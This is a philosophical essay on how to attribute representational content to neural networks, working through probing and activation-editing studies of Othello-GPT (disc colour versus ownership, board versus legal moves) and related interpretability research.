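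He expects less indeterminacy in more complicated systems, because the contents of their parts have to fit together. One of his examples is a brain system that judges either the colour or the movement of dots on a screen, depending on which will be rewarded. One component could represent that most of the dots are red or that the overall colour density is mostly red. Another could represent that the reward depends on the colour of most dots or on the overall colour density. Only two of the four combinations explain the system's choices well, because the components must both concern the number of dots or both concern density. So we can't give each component the vague content "number or density" and ignore how they work together.

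### Several kinds of vehicle in a language model

In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory argues against looking for a single kind of vehicle in a network. In a transformer, a direction in activation space may represent a feature, while the distance between two activations represents a relation. Some codes for tokens work like arbitrary names, with no meaningful relations among them. So two interpretations that seem to compete may both be right if they concern different vehicles.

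Like Shea, Mallory holds that a relation between activations represents something only if the network uses it. Attention heads use such relations through the dot product, which multiplies the numbers in matching positions of two vectors and adds the results. For (2, 1) and (1, 3), it is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. Older recurrent networks compress what they have read into a single vector and, Mallory says, have no operation that computes the relations between the vectors for different words. On this view, the arrangement of those vectors would represent nothing even if it were the same as in a transformer.

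Activations can also differ in ways that don't affect the network's operations. If an attention head reduces 512 activations to 64 numbers before comparing them, it discards some of the differences. A researcher who measures distances using all 512 may find a map that the head does not use.

Mallory originally required a one-to-one match between vehicles and the things they represent, but has since dropped this condition in response to the philosopher Corey Maley. Without it, two vehicles can represent the same thing, as the activations for "sofa" and "couch" might. Some indeterminacy remains, because the relation that an attention head computes between two city names could match both the distance between the cities and how often their names occur together.

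### Do the parts of a network have contents?

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that we have no good reason to assign specific contents to a network's inner parts. In a statistical model that predicts weight from height and age, each variable stands for something definite. By contrast, physicists have simulated fluids on a grid in discrete time steps, and the grid lines correspond to no part of a real fluid, even though the simulation reproduces the large-scale flow. Duede thinks a network's inputs and outputs are like the variables, but its inner units and weights are, as far as we know, more like the grid.

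One of Duede's examples is a network that predicts formation enthalpy, the energy change when a material forms. Its developers reported that the first layer grouped the chemical elements much as the periodic table does, and that later layers represented interactions between them. Duede objects that the developers assumed from the start that layers represent such things. In another example, a heat map that highlights an eagle's beak and white head in a photograph may suggest that the network recognises eagles by these features, but some networks have relied on the blurred backgrounds common in wildlife photographs. Duede adds that if every unit contributes to everything the network represents, changing one weight or retraining the network changes what all the units do, so we should not expect any unit to have a stable meaning.

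These are good objections to reading content from a picture of activations, but they are weaker against interventions. When Radford and colleagues fixed the value of the sentiment unit, the tone of the generated reviews changed as expected, which is evidence that the unit had a specific role. Lässig's experiments suggest that retraining need not change everything, since the relations among output neurons were much the same across networks trained with dropout. These relations varied more among ordinary networks, so Duede's concern remains reasonable for many networks.

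### What an interpretability claim still says

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) asks whether language models represent causal information about real things or only syntactic and statistical properties of words. On Egan's view, the answer depends partly on what we are trying to explain. On Quine's view, both interpretations could be right if they both fit all the facts. On the coarse-content view, a state might not distinguish between the two.

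Under all of these views, interpretability claims are still informative about causes and effects. If a researcher says that a unit represents sentiment, we can expect the unit to have a high value for positive reviews, and generated text to become more positive when someone raises that value. But we may no longer be able to say whether the unit is right. The table shows three reviews for which the unit has a high value.

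| Review | If the unit represents mood | If it represents tone | If nothing decides between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A happy customer praises a product | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| An angry customer complains | Error | Error | Error |
| A paid reviewer praises a product they dislike | Error | Correct | No verdict |

If the unit represents both mood and tone, then in the last case it is wrong about the mood and right about the tone. If it represents only what the two have in common, we would have to say what that is before we could judge the case. For Egan, the verdict depends on the task we use the unit to explain.

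### Errors and generalisation

A realist about content can object that rival interpretations make different predictions. For example, a language model might continue "The key to the cabinets" with "are" instead of "is". Millière and Buckner describe a way to test whether it misrepresented the subject as plural. Researchers check whether a probe decodes "plural" from the activations, then shift the activations towards "singular". If the model now writes "is", this is evidence that the misrepresentation caused the error.

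But the activation might represent the number of the nearest noun, "cabinets", in which case "plural" is correct. If it does, and the model relies on it to choose the verb, the model should make mistakes whenever that noun and the subject differ in number. If the activation represents the number of the subject, the model should usually handle such sentences correctly, including new ones. The realist concludes from this difference that what the activation represents helps explain how the model behaves.

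Egan can reply that the causal facts are enough. Her scientific theory is meant to predict what a mechanism does in any environment, even one where it fails badly. If we know that an activation responds to the nearest noun and determines the verb, we can predict the mistakes without deciding what the activation represents. Millière and Buckner's test does not refute this, because they say the test works only once a theory of content supplies a standard of correctness. Shea reports that Egan similarly criticizes his theory because the contents it assigns don't help explain anything.

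The reply is convincing if we have a complete causal explanation, but researchers have usually tested only some sentences and must guess about the rest. The claim that an activation represents the subject's number is such a guess, and without it they would have fewer predictions until they had worked out the mechanism. Egan allows for this, since she thinks a description of content can stand in for an unfinished theory and guide the search for a mechanism. On that view, the description is useful because it suggests a causal hypothesis that researchers can test directly.

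The case of mood and tone is different, because no causal hypothesis about the network distinguishes the reviewer's mood from the review's tone when an honest reviewer and a paid one write the same words. The two interpretations then disagree only about whether the network has made a mistake. A shop that uses the unit to find dissatisfied customers would say it has made one, while an advertising agency that checks the tone of its reviews would not.

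## Does Othello-GPT represent disc colours or whose discs they are?

A disc's colour and its owner are easier to tell apart than a reviewer's mood and the tone of the review. A disc that nobody flips keeps its colour, but it switches between "mine" and "theirs" whenever the turn passes to the other player. An internal state that tracks the disc's owner should therefore change with the turn, while one that tracks its colour should stay the same.

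### From colours to owners

Li and colleagues first trained linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The probes were wrong at least 20.4 per cent of the time at every layer, compared with 26.7 per cent for an untrained network of the same design, so training seemed to have made little difference. They then tried a two-layer probe with a non-linear step between the layers that sets negative values to zero. The error rate fell to 1.7 per cent on Othello-GPT but stayed above 25 per cent on the untrained network. They concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but that the representation is "nonlinear in an essential way".

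Nanda and colleagues used the same trained network but labelled the discs "mine" or "theirs", and a linear probe could then recover the board almost perfectly. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained an eight-layer network on random games and found the same gap between the two labellings. The table shows the accuracy at the best layer in each study.

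| Labels | Probe | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | Hazineh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | Linear | 79.6% | 75.0% | 75.8% |
| Black, white or empty | Non-linear | 98.3% | 98.7% | – |
| Mine, theirs or empty | Linear | – | 99.6% | 99.5% |

The linear colour probes' accuracy of 75 per cent is only slightly better than a probe could achieve without distinguishing black discs from white. The game starts with four discs and each move adds one, so on average about 34 of the 64 squares are occupied. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed at random between black and white on the others would be right on about 30 + 17 = 47 squares, or 73 per cent.

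*How High Is 0.6?* makes a stricter comparison, using a classifier that is given which player placed each disc but does not compute flips. It gets 80 per cent of squares right for colour, which beats the linear colour probe. For mine and theirs it gets 81 per cent, far below the linear probe's 99 per cent. The linear mine-and-theirs probe must therefore be detecting the effects of flips.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that earlier studies of chess-playing language models found the same pattern, with linear probes succeeding for "mine" and "yours" but failing for white and black. According to the paper, researchers read the chess board at the full stop after each move number, where it is always White's turn. At those points "mine" and "white" describe the same pieces, so comparing the labels also requires positions from Black's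 turns.

### Why a linear probe can read only one of the labels

We can write the labels as numbers. Let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. For a disc on some square, let o be +1 if it is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and let c be +1 if it is black and −1 if it is white.

| Turn t | Owner o | Colour c |
|---|---|---|
| Black to move, +1 | Mine, +1 | Black, +1 |
| Black to move, +1 | Theirs, −1 | White, −1 |
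| White to move, −1 | Mine, +1 | White, −1 |
| White to move, −1 | Theirs, −1 | Black, +1 |

In every row, c = o × t. Multiplying both sides by t gives o = c × t, because t² is always 1. So once the turn is known, the two descriptions carry the same information.

Now suppose the network's activations contain o and t, each along its own direction. A linear probe for colour would need weights a and b and a constant k such that

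ao + bt + k = ot

in all four rows. The top and bottom rows require a + b + k = 1 and −a − b + k = 1. Adding these gives k = 1. The middle rows require −a + b + k = −1 and a − b + k = −1, and adding these gives k = −1. No weights satisfy both conditions. If the four cases are equally common, the best-fitting weights are all zero, and the probe can only guess between black and white. That is close to what the linear colour probes did.

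A single non-linear step is enough to solve the problem, because

ot = |o + t| − 1.

The formula also correctly gives 0 for an empty square, written as o = 0. The probe that Li and colleagues used could compute this absolute value with two hidden units, as max(0, o + t) + max(0, −o − t). It could therefore have read the owner and the turn from the network and multiplied them itself, so its success does not show that the network ever works out a disc's colour.

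If the network stored colour and turn along separate directions, linear probes would succeed for colour and fail for ownership. If it also stored ownership along its own direction, they would succeed for both. In fact, they succeed for ownership and fail for colour, which is good evidence that Othello-GPT has a linear code for ownership and not for colour.

Nanda and colleagues take the episode as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions". The network predicts both players' moves, and the same rule applies to both once we describe the discs as mine and theirs instead of black and white, the labels that seem obvious to a person looking at the board. A failed linear probe is evidence only about the labels tested.

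### What happens when researchers edit a disc

To test whether the network uses the information their probes had found, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations in small steps until the colour probe's output for one chosen disc switched to a different colour. Changing one layer was not enough, because in an example they examined, the next layer restored the disc's original colour. They had to repeat the change in each later layer.

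To score an edit, they counted the legal moves on the altered board and took that many of the network's top-ranked moves. The errors were the illegal moves in that set plus the legal moves missing from it. Editing reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 even on boards that no legal game could produce.

Nanda and colleagues found that simple addition works just as well. They changed the activations x at each layer to

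x + αd,

where d is the linear probe's direction for the label they wanted and α sets the strength of the change. Over 1,000 test cases, this reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they flipped a disc, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased one.

These results show that the network uses the board information to choose its moves, but no single edit shows whether that information is about colour or ownership. If t is fixed, reversing o also reverses c. On Black's turn, for example, changing a disc from "theirs" to "mine" is the same as changing it from white to black. So it makes sense that both methods worked, even though Li and colleagues aimed their edits at colour and Nanda and colleagues aimed theirs at ownership. Erasing a disc doesn't help to decide either, because an empty square is empty under both descriptions.

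Using the same direction on both players' turns is more informative. If the later layers used a colour code, one direction would make the model treat a disc as black on every turn, and the direction for "mine" would have to reverse every turn. Nanda and colleagues used one fixed "mine" direction for each square and layer. Assuming their test cases included both players' turns, that direction must have meant "black" on Black's turns and "white" on White's, because the average could not have fallen to 0.10 errors if it had failed on half the cases.

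Chawla and colleagues repeated this kind of edit on newly trained networks, including some that had learned a variant in which players remove trapped discs instead of flipping them. Linear probes could also distinguish "mine" from "yours" in those networks, and adding the probes' directions changed the predicted moves, as before.

Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time and found that the edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no apparent effect, although the linear probe was still about 99.5 per cent accurate there. In a network with only one layer, a linear probe could read much of the board, but editing the board representation did not change the moves as expected. A linear probe can therefore read information that the network uses little or not at all.

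### Attention heads that switch with the turn

How the network computes the board is also evidence that it represents whose discs they are. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves, or only to the opponent's. From one turn to the next, such a head switches between odd-numbered and even-numbered moves. A network that tracked colours could have used heads that always attended to Black's moves.

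Hazineh and colleagues classify nearly all the attention heads in the third and fourth layers as following either "my" moves or "their" moves, compared with about a quarter in the last layer. They found such heads even in a network with a single layer.

Separating the moves this way is useful if the network labels discs by owner. Two moves ago, the same player was about to move, so a disc that was "mine" then is still "mine" now unless someone has flipped it. One move ago, the other player was about to move, so the label has to be reversed. A head applies the same weights to everything it copies, so if it copied equally from odd and even positions, it would mix labels that need reversing with labels that don't.

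*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* proposes that the attention heads copy each disc's state from earlier positions, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. A simplified version of this mechanism, which the essay calls a rough approximation, matched the output of the real attention layers on 81.8 per cent of discs.

The same essay found that each head's pattern of attention hardly changes from game to game. The heads therefore seem to track whether a move's number is odd or even, not which player made it. One player normally makes all the odd-numbered moves and the other all the even-numbered ones, but this changes when a player has to forfeit a turn.

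### What a test across turns would have to show

Forfeited turns provide a natural test, because the move lists do not mark them. Suppose Black makes a move in a game with no forfeits so far. The table shows what should happen to the network's internal state for a black disc that stays black, depending on what the state tracks.

| What the state tracks | If White can move next | If White forfeits and Black moves again |
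|---|---|---|
| The disc's colour | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Whether the disc belongs to the player about to move | Reverses | Stays the same |
| Whether the disc would belong to the player about to move if nobody ever forfeited | Reverses | Reverses |

Nanda and colleagues describe their labels by odd and even positions, so the labels may no longer match the discs' actual owners after a player forfeits a turn. Their warning about preconceptions could then apply to "mine" and "theirs" as well as to black and white.

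*How High Is 0.6?* reports that Othello-GPT's top-ranked move is legal in 98.67 per cent of positions after a forfeit, compared with 99.94 per cent overall. The network must take account of the forfeit, since White has no legal move for it to predict. Its labels may change to match the actual owners, or they may stay the same while a later layer predicts Black's moves whenever it detects none for White. Reading the labels in these positions would show which of these happens.

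Another test would change only the network's information about whose turn it is. The legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player to move and which belong to the opponent. Layers that read ownership directly can therefore work out the legal moves without information about whether the player is Black or White, but layers that read colour need it.

For example, after Black opens on C5, White can reply on C4, C6 or E6. If it were Black's turn with the same discs on the board, the legal moves would be E3, F3 and F4. Suppose researchers changed only the network's representation of whose turn it is, from White to Black, in a late layer after the network had computed the board state. If the remaining layers use ownership, the network should still predict C4, C6 and E6. If they combine colour with the turn, it should predict E3, F3 and F4 instead. That change would be strong evidence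 for colour, while unchanged predictions would be weaker evidence for ownership, because the edit might have missed the information the network uses.

Individual neurons already provide some evidence of this kind. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, researchers tried to predict each neuron's activation from the answers to a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain square was "mine", "theirs" or empty. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the answers accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in activation.

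Suppose a neuron responds when C5 is empty, D5 holds an opponent's disc and E5 holds one of the current player's, which makes C5 a legal move. On Black's turn, it responds to a white disc on D5 and a black one on E5, and on White's turn it responds to the reverse. A rule about colours would have to list both patterns and say which turn each applies to. The researchers did not also test rules about colours and turns, so they did not compare the two descriptions directly. But if a short rule about owners predicts a neuron well on both players' turns, colour alone does not determine what the neuron does.

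### Structure shared across squares

Linear probes treat the board as a list of unrelated facts. With 64 squares and three labels, they find 192 separate directions. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these directions have common parts. Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each label, and uses the same three label vectors on every square. It also turns the network's activations into a matrix B, which records which label goes with which square. The score for square s having label l is

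rₛ · (B fₗ).

With 52 numbers for each square and two for each label, this probe was 99 per cent accurate. It used 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for the separate linear probes. The square vectors also reflected the board's layout. About 60 per cent of their nearest neighbours belonged to adjacent squares. Two squares' separation in rows and columns accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in their vectors' similarity, compared with 24 per cent when the researchers replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same boards.

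The labels that the paper calls "colors" are "current", "opponent" and "empty", so its results concern who owns each disc. Of the two label dimensions, one mainly separates empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separates the current player's discs from the opponent's. This second distinction therefore works the same way for all 64 squares.

We can use this to imagine reversing the owner of every disc at once. The new pattern could mean that all the discs have changed colour, or that the discs are the same and the turn has passed to the other player, because

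(−c) × t = c × (−t).

Swapping the colour of every disc and whose turn it is doesn't change which discs belong to the player about to move, or which moves are legal. So the full pattern of owners contains less information than the colours and the turn together, but enough to predict the next move.

Lee and colleagues also built a version with separate vectors for rows and columns instead of one vector for each square. Edits based on either version reduced the errors to nearly zero, so successful edits do not show which way of dividing up the board the network uses. The researchers do not claim that Othello-GPT represents the board in either form. They also note that a researcher has to know in advance what structure to look for, which is similar to the earlier warning about preconceptions.

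### What the four views say about the discs

If structure alone determines what a network represents, as Cummins holds, then Othello-GPT represents both the colours of the discs and their owners, because its activations match both. Even then, "black" can mean only "belonging to the player who moved first", because swapping the names of the colours leaves the move lists unchanged.

On Shea's view, training alone does not settle whether the network represents colour or ownership, since both descriptions explain its success equally well. But he also requires the network's processing to be sensitive to the relation in question, and the evidence from edits and neurons suggests that the later layers respond to ownership. I therefore expect a defender of this view to choose ownership, at least until someone tests the effect of changing the turn. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) concludes more cautiously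 from the original edits that the network has a representation of the board with a demonstrated role in prediction. This is true whether the network represents colour or ownership.

The view that content depends on what a simple readout can recover also favours ownership if "simple" means linear. If readouts may also multiply two activations, colour qualifies too, because it is the product of owner and turn. The answer therefore depends on which readouts count as simple.

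For Egan, what Othello-GPT represents depends on what we want to explain. Someone who uses a probe to display the game on a screen would naturally say that the network represents black and white discs, while someone who wants to predict the effect of an edit would do better to talk about "mine" and "theirs". They could still agree that if a researcher changed the turn after Black's opening move on C5, the network would go on predicting C4, C6 and E6, provided its last layers respond only to who owns each disc.

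## Does Othello-GPT represent the board or only the legal moves?

Othello-GPT could predict the next move perfectly without distinguishing between boards that have the same legal moves. Its output already contains the legal moves, so the harder question is whether its activations also represent the rest of the board.

Consider six neighbouring squares in a row, numbered 1 to 6, on Black's turn. The table counts only captures within the row.

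| | Row X | Row Y |
|---|---|---|
| Squares 1 to 6 now | empty, white, black, **white**, black, empty | empty, white, black, **black**, black, empty |
| Where Black can play | 1 | 1 |
| After Black plays on 1 | black, black, black, white, black, empty | black, black, black, black, black, empty |
| Where White can play | 6 | nowhere |

The disc on square 4 makes no difference to Black's move, but it determines whether White can reply on square 6.

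Two lists of moves are next-move equivalent if every possible next move has the same probability after both. They are whole-future equivalent if every possible continuation of the game has the same probability after both. When players choose at random among the legal moves, next-move equivalence means that the same moves are legal after both lists. Two lists that lead to boards differing only on a square like square 4 are next-move equivalent but not whole-future equivalent.

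### Keeping more than the next prediction needs

This difference is easier to study in data simple enough that researchers can calculate the best possible predictions. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step. One of its examples emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats.

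Someone who starts reading at an unknown point can work out how likely each hidden state is. These probabilities are the reader's belief state. Let ηᵢ be the probability of state i, and Tᵢⱼ(x) the probability that a machine in state i emits x and moves to state j. After the token x, the new probability of state j is

η′ⱼ = Σᵢ ηᵢTᵢⱼ(x) / Σᵢ,ₖ ηᵢTᵢₖ(x).

If the reader sees 0 and then 1, the next bit must be the random one, so 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the bit after that is certain to be 0. If the reader instead sees 1 and then 0, there are two equally likely cases. If the 0 was the random bit, the next two bits are 0 and 1. If the 1 was the random bit, the next bit is 1 and the one after it is random. The next bit is therefore again 0 half the time, but the bit after that is 0 only a quarter of the time. The two belief states give the same prediction for the next bit but different predictions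 for the one after it.

Shai and colleagues tested whether a transformer keeps such belief states apart by training one on a process that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ. This process has 36 belief states, many with identical next-token predictions. They fitted a linear map from the network's activations to the belief states. No single layer contained enough information, but all the layers together did. Distances between the fitted points closely matched those between belief states (R² = 0.95) but matched those between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

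Part of that gap arises because the researchers fitted the map to the belief states. But if the activations had contained only the next-token prediction, no map could have separated belief states that share the same prediction.

Shai and colleagues explain the result by noting that a distinction which is irrelevant now may affect a later prediction, so a network that discarded it would do worse later. This argument is strong for recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry forward only their current state. A transformer can look back at every earlier token, so perfect next-token prediction doesn't guarantee that its final activations contain everything the future depends on, as Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) note in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025)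 describes Shai and colleagues as having shown that transformers must represent the whole future, but Shai and colleagues present this as a hypothesis that their experiments support.

A transformer may also keep extra information because it takes little computation to produce. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trained small networks on random walks that had to reach a fixed point after 20 steps. In one version, obstacles let the walker step only up or down from the end point and from the points two squares to its left and right. These three positions have the same next-step probabilities but different futures. Just after the attention step, the transformer's activations still reflected the walker's position at all three. Later layers reshaped the activations towards the next-step probabilities.

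The attention step found the position by averaging the moves. For example, two steps right and one step up average to (2/3, 1/3), and multiplying by three, the number of steps, gives the position (2, 1). Recurrent networks predicted the walks equally well and also contained the position, but they mixed it with other information instead of computing it in a separate stage.

Averaging can't produce an Othello board, because the order of the moves affects which discs flip. But Othello-GPT may still need to work out who owns the discs to find the legal moves, just as the transformer in the grid study needed the position. It could then contain information about who owns discs like the one on square 4 without storing that information for later.

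Othello-GPT's activations seem to represent even the discs that don't affect which moves are legal. Linear probes can read the board almost perfectly from the activations, which they couldn't do if the activations encoded only the legal moves. The network may also use these discs at later turns. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* proposes that attention heads copy each disc's state from earlier positions, which would make a disc useful later even when it doesn't affect the current prediction.

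Shai and colleagues suggest that in games like Othello, belief states correspond to boards, because the board determines the probabilities of all future moves. But different boards can give the same probabilities. If one square is empty and the next player can take it, the game has one move left, and most of the discs could change colour without affecting that move. A network that kept only the information needed to predict future moves could lose track of those discs. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) notes that research on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, had earlier defined states by what they predict. Under that definition, boards that differ only in those discs are the same state.

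### What happens when the network learns a new task

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what networks treat as similar by giving them new tasks. Their transformer had twelve layers, compared with eight in the original Othello-GPT, and its top-ranked move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time. They assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, so lists of moves that led to the same board had the same label. They then trained a copy of the network further on 100 labelled lists. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and looked at how each copy labelled other lists.

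If a network generalises according to the board, it should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and its labels for different boards should be unrelated. Vafa and colleagues measured the first property with a score for respecting states and the second with a score for distinguishing them. On both, 1 is perfect and an uninformative model would get 0. They also tested recurrent networks (RNN and LSTM) and two newer designs that carry a state forward, Mamba and Mamba-2. "Untrained" networks started the labelling task with random weights, and "trained" ones had first learned to predict moves.

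| Network | Respecting states: untrained | Respecting states: trained | Distinguishing states: untrained | Distinguishing states: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Learning to predict moves made all the networks, including the transformer, worse at telling different boards apart. It also made them better at treating identical boards alike, except for the transformer, which did not improve. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks don't use the board to generalise to new tasks.

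They then asked whether the networks were grouping boards by their legal moves. The trained transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.458 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for boards with different ones. The other four networks also scored lower when the legal moves were the same. The next table compares the transformer's results with two ideal cases. Its first row is based on the assumption that both scores use the same scale, so that a score of 0.703 for respecting states corresponds to about 0.30 for separating identical boards.

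| Two lists that lead to | If only the board matters | If only the legal moves matter | Trained transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same board | 0 | 0 | about 0.30 |
| Different boards with the same legal moves | 1 | 0 | 0.458 |
| Different boards with different legal moves | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |

The transformer's results fall between what we would expect if it represented the whole board and if it represented only the legal moves. It separates two different boards with the same legal moves less often than two boards with different legal moves, but more often than two identical boards. The lower rate for boards with the same legal moves may also have a simpler cause, since such boards are probably more alike in other ways, such as how many discs they contain.

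Grouping by legal moves can't explain most of the transformer's low score for distinguishing states either. Its overall score of 0.624 averages pairs with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. That is almost the same as the 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves, so only about one pair in a hundred can have had the same legal moves. The legal moves therefore differed in nearly all the pairs that the transformer failed to separate, and a network that tracked only the legal moves should have separated those pairs.

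Legal moves may matter more in a simpler task that Vafa and colleagues also used, in which an agent moves along a line of five positions. The three middle positions have the same legal moves: step left, step right or stay. The transformer scored 0.626 for positions with the same legal moves and 0.710 for the others. Again, it did not treat positions as the same just because they allowed the same moves.

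### How much the random labels can show

The choice of games limits these results. Two randomly chosen Othello games rarely reach the same board unless they contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could do well just by recognising reordered lists of moves. To prevent this, Vafa and colleagues took one board that players can reach in many ways and used all 210 ten-move lists that lead to it. They also used the shorter lists that begin each of these, for a total of 2,100 lists.

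The test therefore covers only the first ten moves of closely related games. Lists of each length from one to ten are equally common, so about nine in ten randomly chosen pairs differ in length. A network could also tell those boards apart by counting moves, and could do even better by recording which squares players had used, without working out any flips. This may be why the untrained transformer did so well.

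The scores also depend on how many labelled examples of the new task the networks are given. With 10 examples instead of 100, the trained transformer scored 0.862 for respecting states and 0.363 for distinguishing them. With 500, it scored 0.578 and 0.853. The network's internal structure before this extra training was the same in each case, so no single pair of scores measures what that structure represented.

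Vafa and colleagues' other tests more clearly support the view that the networks represent the board. They trained networks to answer questions about the board, again comparing those that had already learned to predict moves with those that started from random weights. The table shows the transformer's accuracy.

| Question | Already trained to predict moves | Started from random weights |
|---|---|---|
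| Are there more black or white discs? | 95.6% | 75.4% |
| Does Black have more discs in the top or bottom half? | 96.5% | 85.5% |
| Does Black have more discs along the edges? | 99.6% | 96.7% |

The legal moves don't determine which colour has more discs, so learning to predict moves must have given the network other information that helps to answer that question. The obvious candidate is information about who owns each disc. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network's activations contained only the legal moves, though it doesn't show that the network used all that information to predict moves.

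Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better scores on the random labels also did better on these questions. They divided the score for respecting states by one minus the score for distinguishing them. Across the ten trained and untrained networks, they report correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between this ratio and accuracy on the three questions, without giving their signs. If we calculate the correlations from the published scores, all three are negative, so networks with higher ratios tended to do worse. The untrained RNN has by far the highest ratio and low accuracy, but the correlations remain negative without it. I therefore put more weight on the questions about the board than on the random labels.

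In a further test, Vafa and colleagues trained networks to output the whole board. Mamba networks often got some discs wrong, yet the incorrect boards frequently had the same legal moves as the real ones. We would expect this if training had made the networks most accurate about the discs that matter for the next move. But some random errors would also leave the legal moves unchanged, as an error on square 4 does in the example. A fair test would compare the networks' incorrect boards with boards that have the same number of random errors. Even then, the result would mainly show how accurately the networks track different discs, because a network can represent a disc and still get it wrong.

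### When the moves come before the board

If Othello-GPT computes the board and then uses it to find the legal moves, the board should appear in an earlier layer than the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this by finding the first layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly. They also applied the network's output step to each layer's activations to find the first layer at which all the legal moves ranked at the top.

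From about move 30, the legal moves were sometimes correct in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. An overly strict criterion for the board could have explained this, since a single wrong square counted as failure. Nanda and colleagues therefore tried requiring only 90 per cent of the squares to be correct, and then only the squares needed to make each legal move playable, but the pattern remained in both cases. If the network computes the right moves before a probe can read even the squares that make them legal, it probably has another way to compute them.

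Late in the game there are simpler ways to predict moves. Few squares are empty, and each is more likely to be legal, so a network could do well by checking whether a square is empty and what surrounds it. The probes also became less accurate towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may not compute the full board because it doesn't need to, or may compute it poorly and rely on another method. The first explanation fits a network that tracks only what affects future moves, because fewer discs matter as the game nears its end.

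But the network still uses the board. When Nanda and colleagues edited discs after move 30, the network averaged 0.112 errors on the altered board, compared with 1.988 without the edit. They propose that the network has several circuits for predicting moves, or that early layers make a rough prediction which later layers refine using the board. Either way, the network would use the board for some of its calculation and a shortcut for the rest.

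### A bag of heuristics

In 2024, researchers who tried to reverse-engineer Othello-GPT concluded that it probably relies on a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each apply to a small part of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* gives one of their examples. If the last move was A4 and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

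This rule is right if the move on A4 captured the discs on B4 and C4. If the move captured discs in another direction instead, some of the discs on B4, C4 and D4 may still belong to the player about to move, and other parts of the network have to correct the mistake. Vafa and colleagues cite this analysis to support their view that the network relies on heuristics instead of the board.

The example doesn't support that contrast very well. The rule determines who owns three discs, so the network is using a heuristic to work out the board. A person who guessed the positions of chess pieces by rules of thumb would still be thinking about a chessboard. The heuristics explain how the network computes the board and why it sometimes gets it wrong. They would show that the network doesn't represent the board only if they led from the move list to the legal moves without determining who owns the discs.

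The work on rule-based neurons suggests that many of Othello-GPT's move predictions pass through those neurons. Layers 0 to 4 seem to build a representation of the board, and neurons in layers 5 and 6 detect patterns that make particular moves legal. To test those neurons, the researchers chose 48 squares outside the centre and, for each square, two patterns that could make a move there legal, such as one on a diagonal and one on a row. They then switched off the neurons associated with one of the two patterns.

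Without these neurons, the move's probability fell by an average of 0.062 when that pattern made it legal, and by 0.031 when only the other pattern did. It dropped below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of cases with the first pattern and 0.76 per cent with the other. So the neurons help the network predict legal moves from particular arrangements of discs, but it usually still gave the move a fair probability without them. The researchers infer that they missed other mechanisms. They also cite evidence of circuits that carry changes of ownership from turn to turn and don't follow simple rules.

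On Shea's view, different layers can represent different things. Middle layers can represent who owns each disc, because later layers use that information to find the legal moves. The last layers can represent the legal moves themselves, and late in the game, some early activations may do so too.

### Other networks trained on Othello

The original network might be unusual, so Yuan and Søgaard tested seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. After training on the full set of random games, every model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates were between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent.

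A transformer could predict two moves correctly without having kept the extra discs that the second seems to require in the rows at the start, because it can add its first move to the list and calculate the board again. The size of the increase in errors is puzzling, because two steps with error rates below 0.1 per cent should give a combined rate below about 0.2 per cent if the models produce the second move in the same way as the first. Whatever the cause, these errors concern how reliably the models predict moves, not what they represent.

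Yuan and Søgaard mainly argue that different models learn similar internal structures. They fitted a linear map from one model's final activations to another's, sometimes without specifying which activations came from the same position. The average similarity was between 69 and 97 per cent. They also found that the square with the internal code closest to that of the model's top-ranked move was often next to that move on the board. They regard this as stronger evidence that the models learn the board's layout than probes provide.

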